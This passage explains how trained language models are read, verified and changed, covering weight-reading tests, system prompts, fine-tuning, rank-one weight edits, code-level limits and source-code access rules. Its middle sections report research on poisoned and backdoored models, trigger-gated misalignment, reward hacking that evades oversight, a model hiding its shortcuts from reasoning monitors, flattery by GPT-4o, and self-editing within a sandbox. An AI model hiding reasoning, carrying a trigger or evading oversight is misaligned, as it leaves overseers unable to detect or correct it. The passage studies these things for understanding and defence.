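Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this rule should fail on a long list, because the extra text would lower the average. When they tested the complete model on long nested lists, it wrongly predicted a single bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. People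 can rarely predict faults like this from learned weights, as they often can from source code.

The method takes too much computation and research time to use on the most capable models. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with translations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

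*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Ordinary models may be more readable than researchers had assumed. Because of superposition, many researchers stopped studying individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that describe a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's feed-forward neurons give an equally sparse description without an additional network.

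The result counts against the view that single neurons are too mixed to be worth studying, but it does not by itself recover an algorithm. Even if every neuron had a single function, one concept could still be spread over hundreds of neurons. Labelling the neurons would give researchers something like the variable names that a compiler discards, but they would still have to work out how the neurons together produce an answer.

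### How well language models read weights

Language models can do some of this work. The MIT group that had Astra write game-playing networks also showed it the weights of trained ones and asked which game each network played. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the test, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered correctly 12 times out of 12. Both models did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so they had used the weights to answer.

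They had mostly used the first layer, which is the easiest to read because each of its weights belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculated the strength of these weights with three lines of Python and plotted them. In the plot for Breakout, the squares where the paddle can move form a line along the bottom.

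To test whether Astra could read more than positions, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In one, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets. Astra correctly described the layout, with moving hazards and a goal in the bottom row, but it called the game Frogger and did not identify the spaceship as the source of the hazards. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand still to hit it.

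A model can also give the right answer by recognizing a famous dataset. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this on Claude Opus 5.5 with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Ahmed changed the order of the network's outputs, which does not affect how well it works. Opus 5.5 correctly found that the four vehicle outputs belonged together. It then named the outputs from memory, using the dataset's standard order, and misidentified all nine pairs it interpreted. For example, it labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse.

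Another of Ahmed's networks classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured one output, which stood for trees. But it misidentified the task as sorting photographs of animals, so it labelled the output "frog". Ahmed ran most tests only once and gave the model no tools, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be beyond any reader. Still, the results show that a correct answer about a famous dataset is weak evidence that a model understood the weights.

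Astra did much better with tools. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduces WEBench, a set of 210 tasks that involve reading, checking, repairing or writing the weights of small networks. Astra could analyse the weights with Python, but it could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances.

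| What settles the correct answer | Instances passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 |
| How the network behaves on real data that Astra cannot see | 514 of 742 |

One task can be solved from the weights alone. A network contains six counters, and Astra has to say after how many steps each output starts to repeat. The number can exceed ten trillion, but a single run shows only 1,024 steps. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and calculated when the cycles coincide. It passed all 20 instances without running the network. A program had constructed these weights, and Astra passed all 478 instances with constructed weights.

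Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights. In one task, a network recognizes 20 breeds, and Astra had to combine them into ten pairs of look-alikes without seeing any photographs. It averaged the two breeds' weights, so a photograph that scored 8 for the right breed and 2 for its look-alike would score 5 for the pair and lose to another pair that scored 6. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position would have worked for eight of the ten networks. Astra submitted the average or something close to it all ten times, without testing it. When the researchers told it only that the values entering the network's last layer are never negative, it found the better rule by itself.

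Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Astra's successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29 of 30 instances from ten tasks on which Astra had done worst, while Astra passed 13. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 76% and Gemini 4 Neon 60%, while no open-weight model passed more than 20%. The choice of instances exaggerates the progress, because Astra may have failed some of them by bad luck. But on the 15 instances that depended on photographs the models could not see, passes rose from 1 to 14, too large a change to be mostly luck. The learned networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000 weights, so the results do not show that any model could read a chatbot's weights this way.

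### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

An auditor often wants to know whether a model hides something, and finding that out may be easier than recovering the model's whole algorithm. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million weights each and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared in its input. Astra could read the weights as text but not run code.

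| What Astra had to identify | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 answers right about one time in six, so the second result is weak evidence. The result for the lying and scamming adapters is better than chance, but the 32 trials reused only four adapters, two harmful and two harmless. Astra did no better than guessing on the adapters with a backdoor.

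Astra never found a trigger, even when it identified the right model. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that a few very rare tokens had trained weights, whereas in the clean model their weights still looked random. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, it usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

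The test was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because Astra always had a clean model or a harmless adapter to compare. An auditor of a company's chatbot would normally have one set of weights and no clean copy, but could use code and run the model. Anyone who could read machine code could see the hidden instructions in Thompson's compiler, whereas an auditor can read all of a poisoned model's weights without learning the keyword or what it does.

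### Proving a property without recovering the algorithm

People can sometimes guarantee what a neural network does without understanding how it does it. Formal verification proves that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The property might be that no tiny change to a certain image changes how the network classifies it, or that two networks always give nearly the same output. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because a forward pass always ends, but the proofs can require enormous computation.

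The two-layer fee network shows why. For a loan of d days, it computes

5 × ReLU(d − 14) − 5 × ReLU(d − 15).

To prove that it never charges more than 5, even for fractions of a day, consider which neurons have a positive total:

- If d is at most 14, neither does, and the fee is 0.
- If d is between 14 and 15, only the first does, and the fee is 5(d − 14), which is at most 5.
- If d is 15 or more, neither total is negative, and the fee is 5(d − 14) − 5(d − 15) = 5.

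Each case fixes which neurons pass their totals on unchanged and which replace them with 0, so within a case the network reduces to a simple formula. But n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large networks. Their tool, Reluplex, skips many cases by showing that they are impossible or irrelevant. They used it on experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons and therefore up to about 10⁹⁰ cases.

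Faster tools calculate bounds instead. For loans of 0 to 30 days, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 16 and the second's between 0 and 15. A tool that treats them separately can only bound the fee between −75 and 80. These bounds are correct but too wide to be useful, because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same d. Tracking this dependence or splitting the range of d gives tighter bounds, but both take more computation. Methods like these can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually only for very small changes to one image at a time.

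Some networks have a structure that makes proofs easier. In one WEBench task, Astra had to merge parts of two photo classifiers, each with 128 ReLU neurons. Astra noticed that the inputs to these neurons are never negative and that about 110 neurons in each part have no negative weight or bias. The weighted sums in those neurons, including the bias, are therefore never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and a proof needs only one case per neuron. Astra combined these neurons into a small matrix and passed all 70 instances. The reasoning holds for every possible photograph, but the researchers had made this approach possible by training some neurons without negative weights.

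Astra was also right every time it had to prove whether two small networks agree over a whole range of inputs. But it passed only 32 of 57 verification instances that depended on real photographs, such as deciding which proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy. A proof needs an exact range of inputs, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels are photographs of a pug. For a chatbot, the property to be proved is also hard to define, because nobody has an exact test for whether advice is harmful.

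## Ways to change what a trained model does

Nobody can yet read a chatbot's weights as a programmer reads source code, but developers have to change what chatbots do, sometimes within hours. When a library extends its loans from 14 to 30 days, a programmer changes one number in the lending software, knows in advance which loans the change affects, and can check the result and put the old number back. A trained model has no such line of code to edit, but developers can rewrite its system prompt, train it further, edit some of its weights directly, or restrict it with ordinary code.

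| Change | How local is it? | Can people foresee the effect? | Can they check it? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line of source code | Affects only what depends on that line | Usually | By reading, testing and sometimes proof | Yes |
| System prompt | Can affect every answer | Roughly | By testing | Yes, by deleting the text |
| Further training | Can affect every answer | Roughly, with surprises | By testing | Only by restoring an old copy, which loses everything learned since |
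| Direct weight edit | Changes few weights, but can affect many answers | Sometimes | By testing | Yes, by restoring the old numbers |
| Ordinary code around the model | Affects only the actions it covers | Yes, for those actions | By reading, testing and sometimes proof | Yes |

Undoing a change restores the system's earlier behaviour. It does not call back a message or a payment that the system has already sent.

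### System prompts

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change. The operator edits a few sentences, and the new text applies to every conversation from then on. Attention layers can move information from those sentences to any later position, so one sentence can shift the score of every token in every answer.

An instruction lowers the probability of unwanted behaviour but does not rule it out. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a probability of about 67%. An instruction to avoid that token that lowers its score by 3 would reduce the probability to about 9%. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, however firmly the operator words the instruction.

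On May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours Grok told users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, which has not happened. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the false statements were unrelated to users' questions. In a statement that IT-Online quotes, xAI blamed an unauthorized modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

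xAI did not publish the changed wording. Grok told users that its prompt required it to raise the subject even in reply to unrelated questions, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that a language model is not a reliable source on this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the instruction covered every answer or whether the model carried a narrower instruction into answers where it did not belong. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust around that time, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. To find out, engineers would have to run the model with both versions of the prompt and compare the answers.

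xAI responded with methods that software teams use for source code. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The person who made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

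Review controls who may change a prompt and lets readers see what the operator asked for, but it is less useful for predicting how the model will respond. When Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI traced the fault to old instructions that a software update had reactivated for about 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and some of those posts were extremist. xAI's engineers had the complete prompt, but by the company's account they needed experiments to find out which lines had caused the trouble. They could then remove those lines without retraining the model.

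### Further training

Further training changes the weights in the same small steps of gradient descent that produced them. Even in a single neuron, a step that corrects the answer for a three-week loan also changes the answer for a two-week loan. In a language model, all subjects share the same billions of weights, so training on one subject can change answers on another.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had combined several changes, including a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had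 kept sycophancy in check.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update. On April 27 engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

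Restoring an old file of weights undoes further training exactly, if the developer kept the file, but it also removes any improvements that training made. A programmer who finds that one of five changes to a program was bad can usually remove it and keep the other four. OpenAI's engineers could not remove the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from the finished weights, and would have had to train the model again without them.

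*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, describes a strange side effect of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, by which the researchers mean hostile to people or their interests. Some included arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

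The researchers trained other copies to narrow down the cause. One copy learned from secure code and stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Another also stayed normal after learning from the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user explained that they needed it for a class on computer security. The effect of the insecure code therefore depended on what the surrounding conversation implied about the assistant. A programmer can work out from a piece of insecure code what an attacker could do with it, but not that training on 6,000 such examples would change how a model talks about ruling the world.

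Another copy learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. It gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

*Nature* published an extended version of the work in January 2026, in which some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also from 2026, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why the effect spreads. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training tended to produce a generally misaligned model, because that was a more efficient way to fit the examples.

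Training a model on minor misbehaviour can also make it misbehave more seriously. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on shortcuts that would do only minor harm raised the model's rate of successful reward hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm from 28% to 78%. In a second test, fine-tuning on examples that included no oversight raised the rate of reward hacking that required the model to evade oversight from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the behaviour to generalise.

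All of these experiments used training sets full of bad examples, which developers try to avoid. They show that narrow training can have broad effects, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary development. The effects may also be easy to reverse once noticed. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal answers in models with emergent misalignment.

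Training sometimes hides the evidence that developers need to notice a problem. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and gradient descent can produce either change because both lower the penalty.

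Over a training run in which a penalty covered the model's reasoning, terms associated with hacking became 61% less common there, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning very likely caused the increase. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage with the most important figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

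A developer who judged the first run by the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small, and the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

### Editing weights directly

Researchers who think they know which weights cause a fault can change those weights and leave the rest alone. Many of these edits are rank-one, which means that two lists of numbers, u and v, determine the whole change to a matrix W:

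new W = W + uvᵀ.

The weight in row i and column j changes by uᵢ × vⱼ. A matrix of 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns has about 3.7 million weights, but a rank-one edit to it needs only 1,024 + 3,584 = 4,608 numbers. If x is the input to the matrix, its output changes by

u(v · x).

The edit therefore always moves the output along the same direction, u, by an amount that depends on how closely the input x matches v. If v · x is zero, the output stays the same.

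This describes one layer exactly, but it can mislead people about the whole model. The input x comes from earlier layers and may match v in texts nobody anticipated, and later layers use the changed output. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues made a language model broadly misaligned by training a rank-one change in a single layer.

### How Astra stopped Qwen's loops

The best-known weight edit of 2026 comes from the MIT group that had GPT-6 Astra write game-playing networks. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Chinese open model, better at mathematics without gradient descent. Astra could use Python to analyse and change the weights, and could run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts.

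The small model was known to often repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) uses the logs that the MIT group published to reconstruct how Astra dealt with this.

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained useful reasoning, and the other contained a looping version of it.
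2. It ran the model on all eight texts and recorded the row of 1,024 numbers that one layer held for each token. It averaged the rows for the looping texts and for the useful texts, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is u, the direction in which the model's numbers move when it loops.
3. In two layers, it looked at the matrix that writes the layer's output. Each column w of the matrix contributes to that output, and u · w is the part of its contribution that points towards looping. Astra subtracted a multiple α of that part:

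   new w = w − α(u · w)u.

Suppose that u and w each have two numbers instead of 1,024, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1). Then u · w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If α is 1, the new column is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along u, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If α is 6, the new column is (−5.2, −8.6), whose part along u is −10. The column now pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as it used to push the model towards it. Because every column changes by a multiple of the same u, the edit to each matrix is rank-one.

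Astra found u in about 15 minutes but took about eight hours to decide which columns to change and by how much. It tested each version on new practice problems. The original model solved about 9% of them. Changing every column with α = 1 raised this to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. A random direction gave only 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in each of the two layers, and the edited model solved 55%. This edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

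| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. The model could already solve many of these problems, and the edit let it finish. Maier reports that when Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the model's score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The MIT group concluded that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability.

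The experiment drew a lot of criticism, mostly for how the MIT group presented it. The group's summary describes Astra as "natively editing" the weights, right after describing how Astra recognized games from raw weights alone. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that these were different techniques. Astra repaired Qwen by writing Python programs and running the model repeatedly, as machine-learning engineers routinely do.

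*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, 2026) identifies the technique as a special case of activation steering. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen direction to the model's internal numbers while it runs. Software that adds u(v · x) to the layer's output at every token has the same effect as the edited matrix. The paper also points out that Astra's instructions had mentioned looping as a possible problem, so Astra did not have to discover it unaided.

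Barry went further and replaced most of Astra's search with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best numbers under a set of linear conditions. The program chooses the v with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, such that

v · x ≤ −δ for every token in a loop, and

|v · x| ≤ ε for every token of useful reasoning.

The first condition pushes looping text away from u by at least δ. The second keeps the change to other text below a small ε, which makes locality an explicit aim. In practice no v met every condition, so the program allows violations but adds a penalty for each one. Solving it took about a minute. The resulting edit changed about 16,000 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's. In Barry's tests, the model with this edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% with Astra's.

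The rest of Astra's work was finding u. Barry tried a version that used a simple repeated-text detector, and no language model, to get u from Qwen's own answers. It scored 47.8%. ZhiW found a larger advantage for Astra's short invented texts over the model's real answers, so the invented texts may have been the cleverest part of the edit.

Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing, and compares editing weights to patching a compiled binary. An AI that can do it is impressive, but people normally change a program by editing its source code and recompiling, and should likewise normally change a model by training it. The comparison is fair for most purposes, though patching a binary is still useful when somebody needs a small repair quickly, as with Astra's edit.

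Astra could predict the direction of the effect but had to find its size by experiment. The edit's effects were also broader than the 0.016% figure suggests, since Astra worked on mathematics and the score for following instructions tripled. That improvement was welcome, but the same mechanism could also do damage. Maier notes that Astra's edit reached only 14.1% on MATH-500 with 25 forward passes instead of 50, and that Astra made only one attempt at each budget. The MIT group did not test whether different sampling settings would have stopped the loops without an edit. The change is easy to inspect and undo, however, because the group published the exact difference between the old and new weights. An engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model and repeated its evaluation.

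Other researchers derive edits from training or from prompts. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes two copies of a model, one towards a behaviour such as sycophancy and one towards its opposite. It subtracts one set of weight changes from the other to get a direction, then adds a multiple of that direction to the model's weights or subtracts it from them. This method reduced sycophancy, but it can also make a model misaligned. Before it damaged the model's general abilities, it often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did.

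A prompt can even work as a weight edit in disguise. Suppose that a system prompt changes the input of a matrix from x to x + c. The output becomes W(x + c), which is also what x alone would give if the matrix were

W + (Wc)xᵀ / |x|².

The added part is rank-one, but it contains x, so it differs for each token. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) extends this idea to whole transformers and derives a method for condensing the effect into a fixed edit that works for all tokens. An operator could then make an instruction permanent instead of repeating it in every conversation, but would lose the main advantage of a system prompt, which is that people can read it.

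### A model that edits its own weights

Later in November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights. Earlier self-improvement systems had usually relied on gradient descent. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), for example, the model writes its own fine-tuning data, and ordinary training then changes the weights. Fan and colleagues ruled out training. A model could write Python code to read and change its weights, look at its internal numbers, and use 20 forward passes to compare its answers with and without an edit.

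Like the smaller model in its family, the model with 27 billion weights often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. In one session it compared 20 answers that had finished with 20 that had not, found a direction that separated them, and removed 5% of that direction from two matrices in its ninth layer. This is a rank-one edit to each matrix, like Astra's but much weaker. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

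In another session, a simpler edit produced a larger gain of 6.6 points. The model added 0.5 to one kind of bias in every layer that had it, which changed how those layers carry information forward through a text. After the change, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Such a uniform shift is more like adjusting a setting than correcting a line of code. The model found a setting that its developers had apparently left at a poor value for long answers, which is useful but does not require it to understand its own reasoning.

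Fan and colleagues report that accuracy rose and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. In five of them, the model withdrew its edit. Each of the three edits it submitted started from the original weights and replaced the previous edit rather than building on it.

Smaller models did badly. The model with two billion weights made no edit. The four-billion model made changes that broke it in its own tests, then withdrew them. The nine-billion model added random noise and submitted the edit although its tests did not support it, and its score fell from 47.5% to 0%. Anyone using that model to improve itself would have needed a copy of the old weights to undo the edit.

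In a second task, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The damaged copy solved none of the problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It measured the copy's matrices and found a weight in one of them that was 1,397 times the typical size for that matrix. No other matrix it examined had an outlier above about 162 times the typical size. It capped the extreme values in that matrix and, as a precaution, in 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original.

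The precaution was a mistake. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%. The model had found the fault correctly, but its 19 unnecessary changes lowered the copy's score by 22 points, and it had not tested the repair without them. The repair also helped on problems with images, although the model had worked only with mathematics in text. Across six sets of these problems, which the damaged copy had mostly failed, accuracy returned to 83% of the original's. One would expect this from repairing a fault that affected everything, so it does not mean that an edit for one purpose will usually help with others.

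### Rules in ordinary code

Developers can also leave the model as it is and limit what its outputs can do. A language model only produces tokens. To move money, delete a file or send an email, it needs ordinary software that turns some of those tokens into actions, and programmers can write rules into that software. Suppose that a company lets a model pay its suppliers through this function:

```python
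def pay(amount, recipient):
    if 0 < amount <= 500 and recipient in approved:
        send_money(amount, recipient)
```

If the function is the model's only route to the company's bank account, and the model cannot change the function or the list of approved recipients, then no single payment can exceed 500 or go to anyone not on the list. This holds for any weights, any prompt and any input. None of the other three methods offers this guarantee. A system prompt with the same limit, for example, would only make larger payments unlikely. A reader can verify the guarantee from three lines of code, and a programmer can lower the limit to 300 by changing one number.

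The rule covers exactly what the programmer wrote. The model could still make 20 payments of 500, unless the programmer also limits the daily total, and it could pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. A rule to pay only genuine invoices would be more useful, but no short piece of code can check whether an invoice is genuine. The company could require an employee to approve each payment. Code can guarantee that the employee pressed the approval button, but not that they looked at the invoice.

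Permissions like these work best with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system refuses every request outside a fixed set. A sandboxed program might have access to one folder and no internet connection. The guarantee depends on the operating system being correct, so a formally verified kernel such as seL4 makes it stronger.

Fan and colleagues had to build restrictions of this kind for their experiment. The Python session disabled gradients and blocked code that ran an optimizer, loaded a model, started another process or used the network, so the model being tested could run only in the forward passes that the researchers counted. It also blocked edits that multiplied a whole matrix by one number, because these would act like a change in sampling temperature. It allowed the edit that raised one kind of bias in every layer, because no rule covered it. The code could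 enforce the researchers' definition of a permitted edit, but they needed tests on new problems to tell whether an edit was good.

Filters check what goes into or comes out of a model. Some can block a token exactly, because inference software can remove it from the list before choosing the next token, which makes its probability zero. In the earlier example with three tokens, removing the first gives the other two probabilities of about 73% and 27%. However, the model can often express the same idea with other tokens. A filter for the word "kill" would block a question about how to kill a frozen program and let through a threat that avoids the word.

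A rule about meaning, such as a ban on medical advice or threats, therefore usually needs a second trained model to classify each text. Ordinary code can then block every answer that the second model rejects. But the classifications come from learned weights, so the operator again has to rely on tests. The second model can miss a threat or reject a harmless question about how to kill a frozen program, and further training to correct either mistake may have side effects. A second model still helps if its mistakes differ from those of the first, and a filter is easier to test than a chatbot because its task is much narrower.

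The simplest restriction is to shut the system off. An operating system can end the process that runs a model without the model's cooperation, just as it can close a frozen word processor, and the weights then have no effect on the processor. This works only on machines the operator controls. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it on their own computer without the original developer's filters and permissions. Shutting a system off also stops its useful work, so operators must decide when to do it, and they may again depend on a trained model to detect problems.

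Restrictions in code have failed because of bugs, wrong settings, excessive permissions and ways around them that their designers overlooked. Programmers can usually trace such a failure to a particular rule or omission and correct it, and the correction need not change how the model answers anything else.

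## What access to source code gives auditors and regulators

Customers, regulators and independent auditors can examine only the parts of an AI system that its developer publishes or hands over. Lawmakers and licence writers have usually asked for source code, because it is the most useful thing to have for ordinary software. With a trained model, people disagree about what counts as the source and how much an outsider could learn from it.

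### What counts as a model's source

The GNU General Public License, which covers GCC and the Linux kernel, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". By this definition, a deliberately scrambled C file is not source code, because programmers would rather edit the original. The line of C is the preferred form for any change to the library's fee function, but for a trained model the preferred form depends on the change.

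| Change | What a developer would want to have |
|---|---|
| Run the model on a different chip | Weights and inference software |
| Teach it a new task or a different manner | Weights, fine-tuning code and new examples |
| Remove the influence of particular documents | Training data, training code and enough computing power to train again |
| Change the number of layers | The same |

People who regard the weights as the source point out that most changes are of the second kind, and that even the original developers usually fine-tune a model instead of starting again. But people can also patch an executable, and that does not make it source code. A developer that publishes only the weights keeps the data and training code for its own use, which suggests that its preferred form for modifying a model includes them.

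In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. To meet it, developers must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, and let anyone use, study, change and share them. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they need not release the data itself. The Initiative argued that a hospital, for example, may lawfully train a model on patient records that it cannot publish. Few well-known models met even this standard. OLMo and Pythia, two families of research models, passed the Initiative's review, but Meta's Llama 2 failed.

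The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the General Public License, said the same month that it would not call a machine-learning application free unless its training data were free too. It accepted that a hospital can have good reasons to withhold records, but would still call a model trained on them nonfree. The Software Freedom Conservancy also objected to the missing data. Meta thought the definition was too strict and kept calling its Llama models open source, although their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask it for permission.

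For auditing, critics who want the training data itself, rather than a description of it, have the stronger argument, because a description such as "web pages collected in March" would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among those pages. When the training data are public, as with Open-1B, outsiders can at least search the text.

Debian's guidelines require source code for every program in the system. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, calls models with a free licence but secret training data "ToxicCandy". In April 2025 Zhou proposed a vote to declare that such models do not meet the guidelines. Other developers worried about programs Debian already included, such as software for recognizing printed text, and about where the project would store huge datasets or find the computers to retrain models. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May to allow more discussion. That left the team that admits software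 to Debian to decide on each package individually.

### Source code under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. National market surveillance authorities enforce them. Under paragraph 13 of *Article 74*, an authority can obtain a high-risk system's source code if it gives reasons and meets two conditions:

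- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight.
- It has exhausted tests and audits that use the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The authority must keep what it receives confidential.

It makes sense to treat source code as the last resort for trained models, because regulators can usually learn more from data and tests. Authorities can also obtain documentation and the data sets a provider used for training and testing, as the law firm CMS notes. Many high-risk systems will run on another company's general-purpose model. If an authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 75, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the Office 30 days to supply whatever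 it considers relevant.

The Act does not define source code, and Article 74(13) does not mention weights. For a system like the payment neuron, the authority could not learn from the code alone which rule the company follows. Annex VII of the Act explicitly gives the bodies that certify some high-risk systems access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, again as a last resort. Market surveillance authorities could probably also obtain weights under the EU's general product rules, which let them demand technical data and embedded software.

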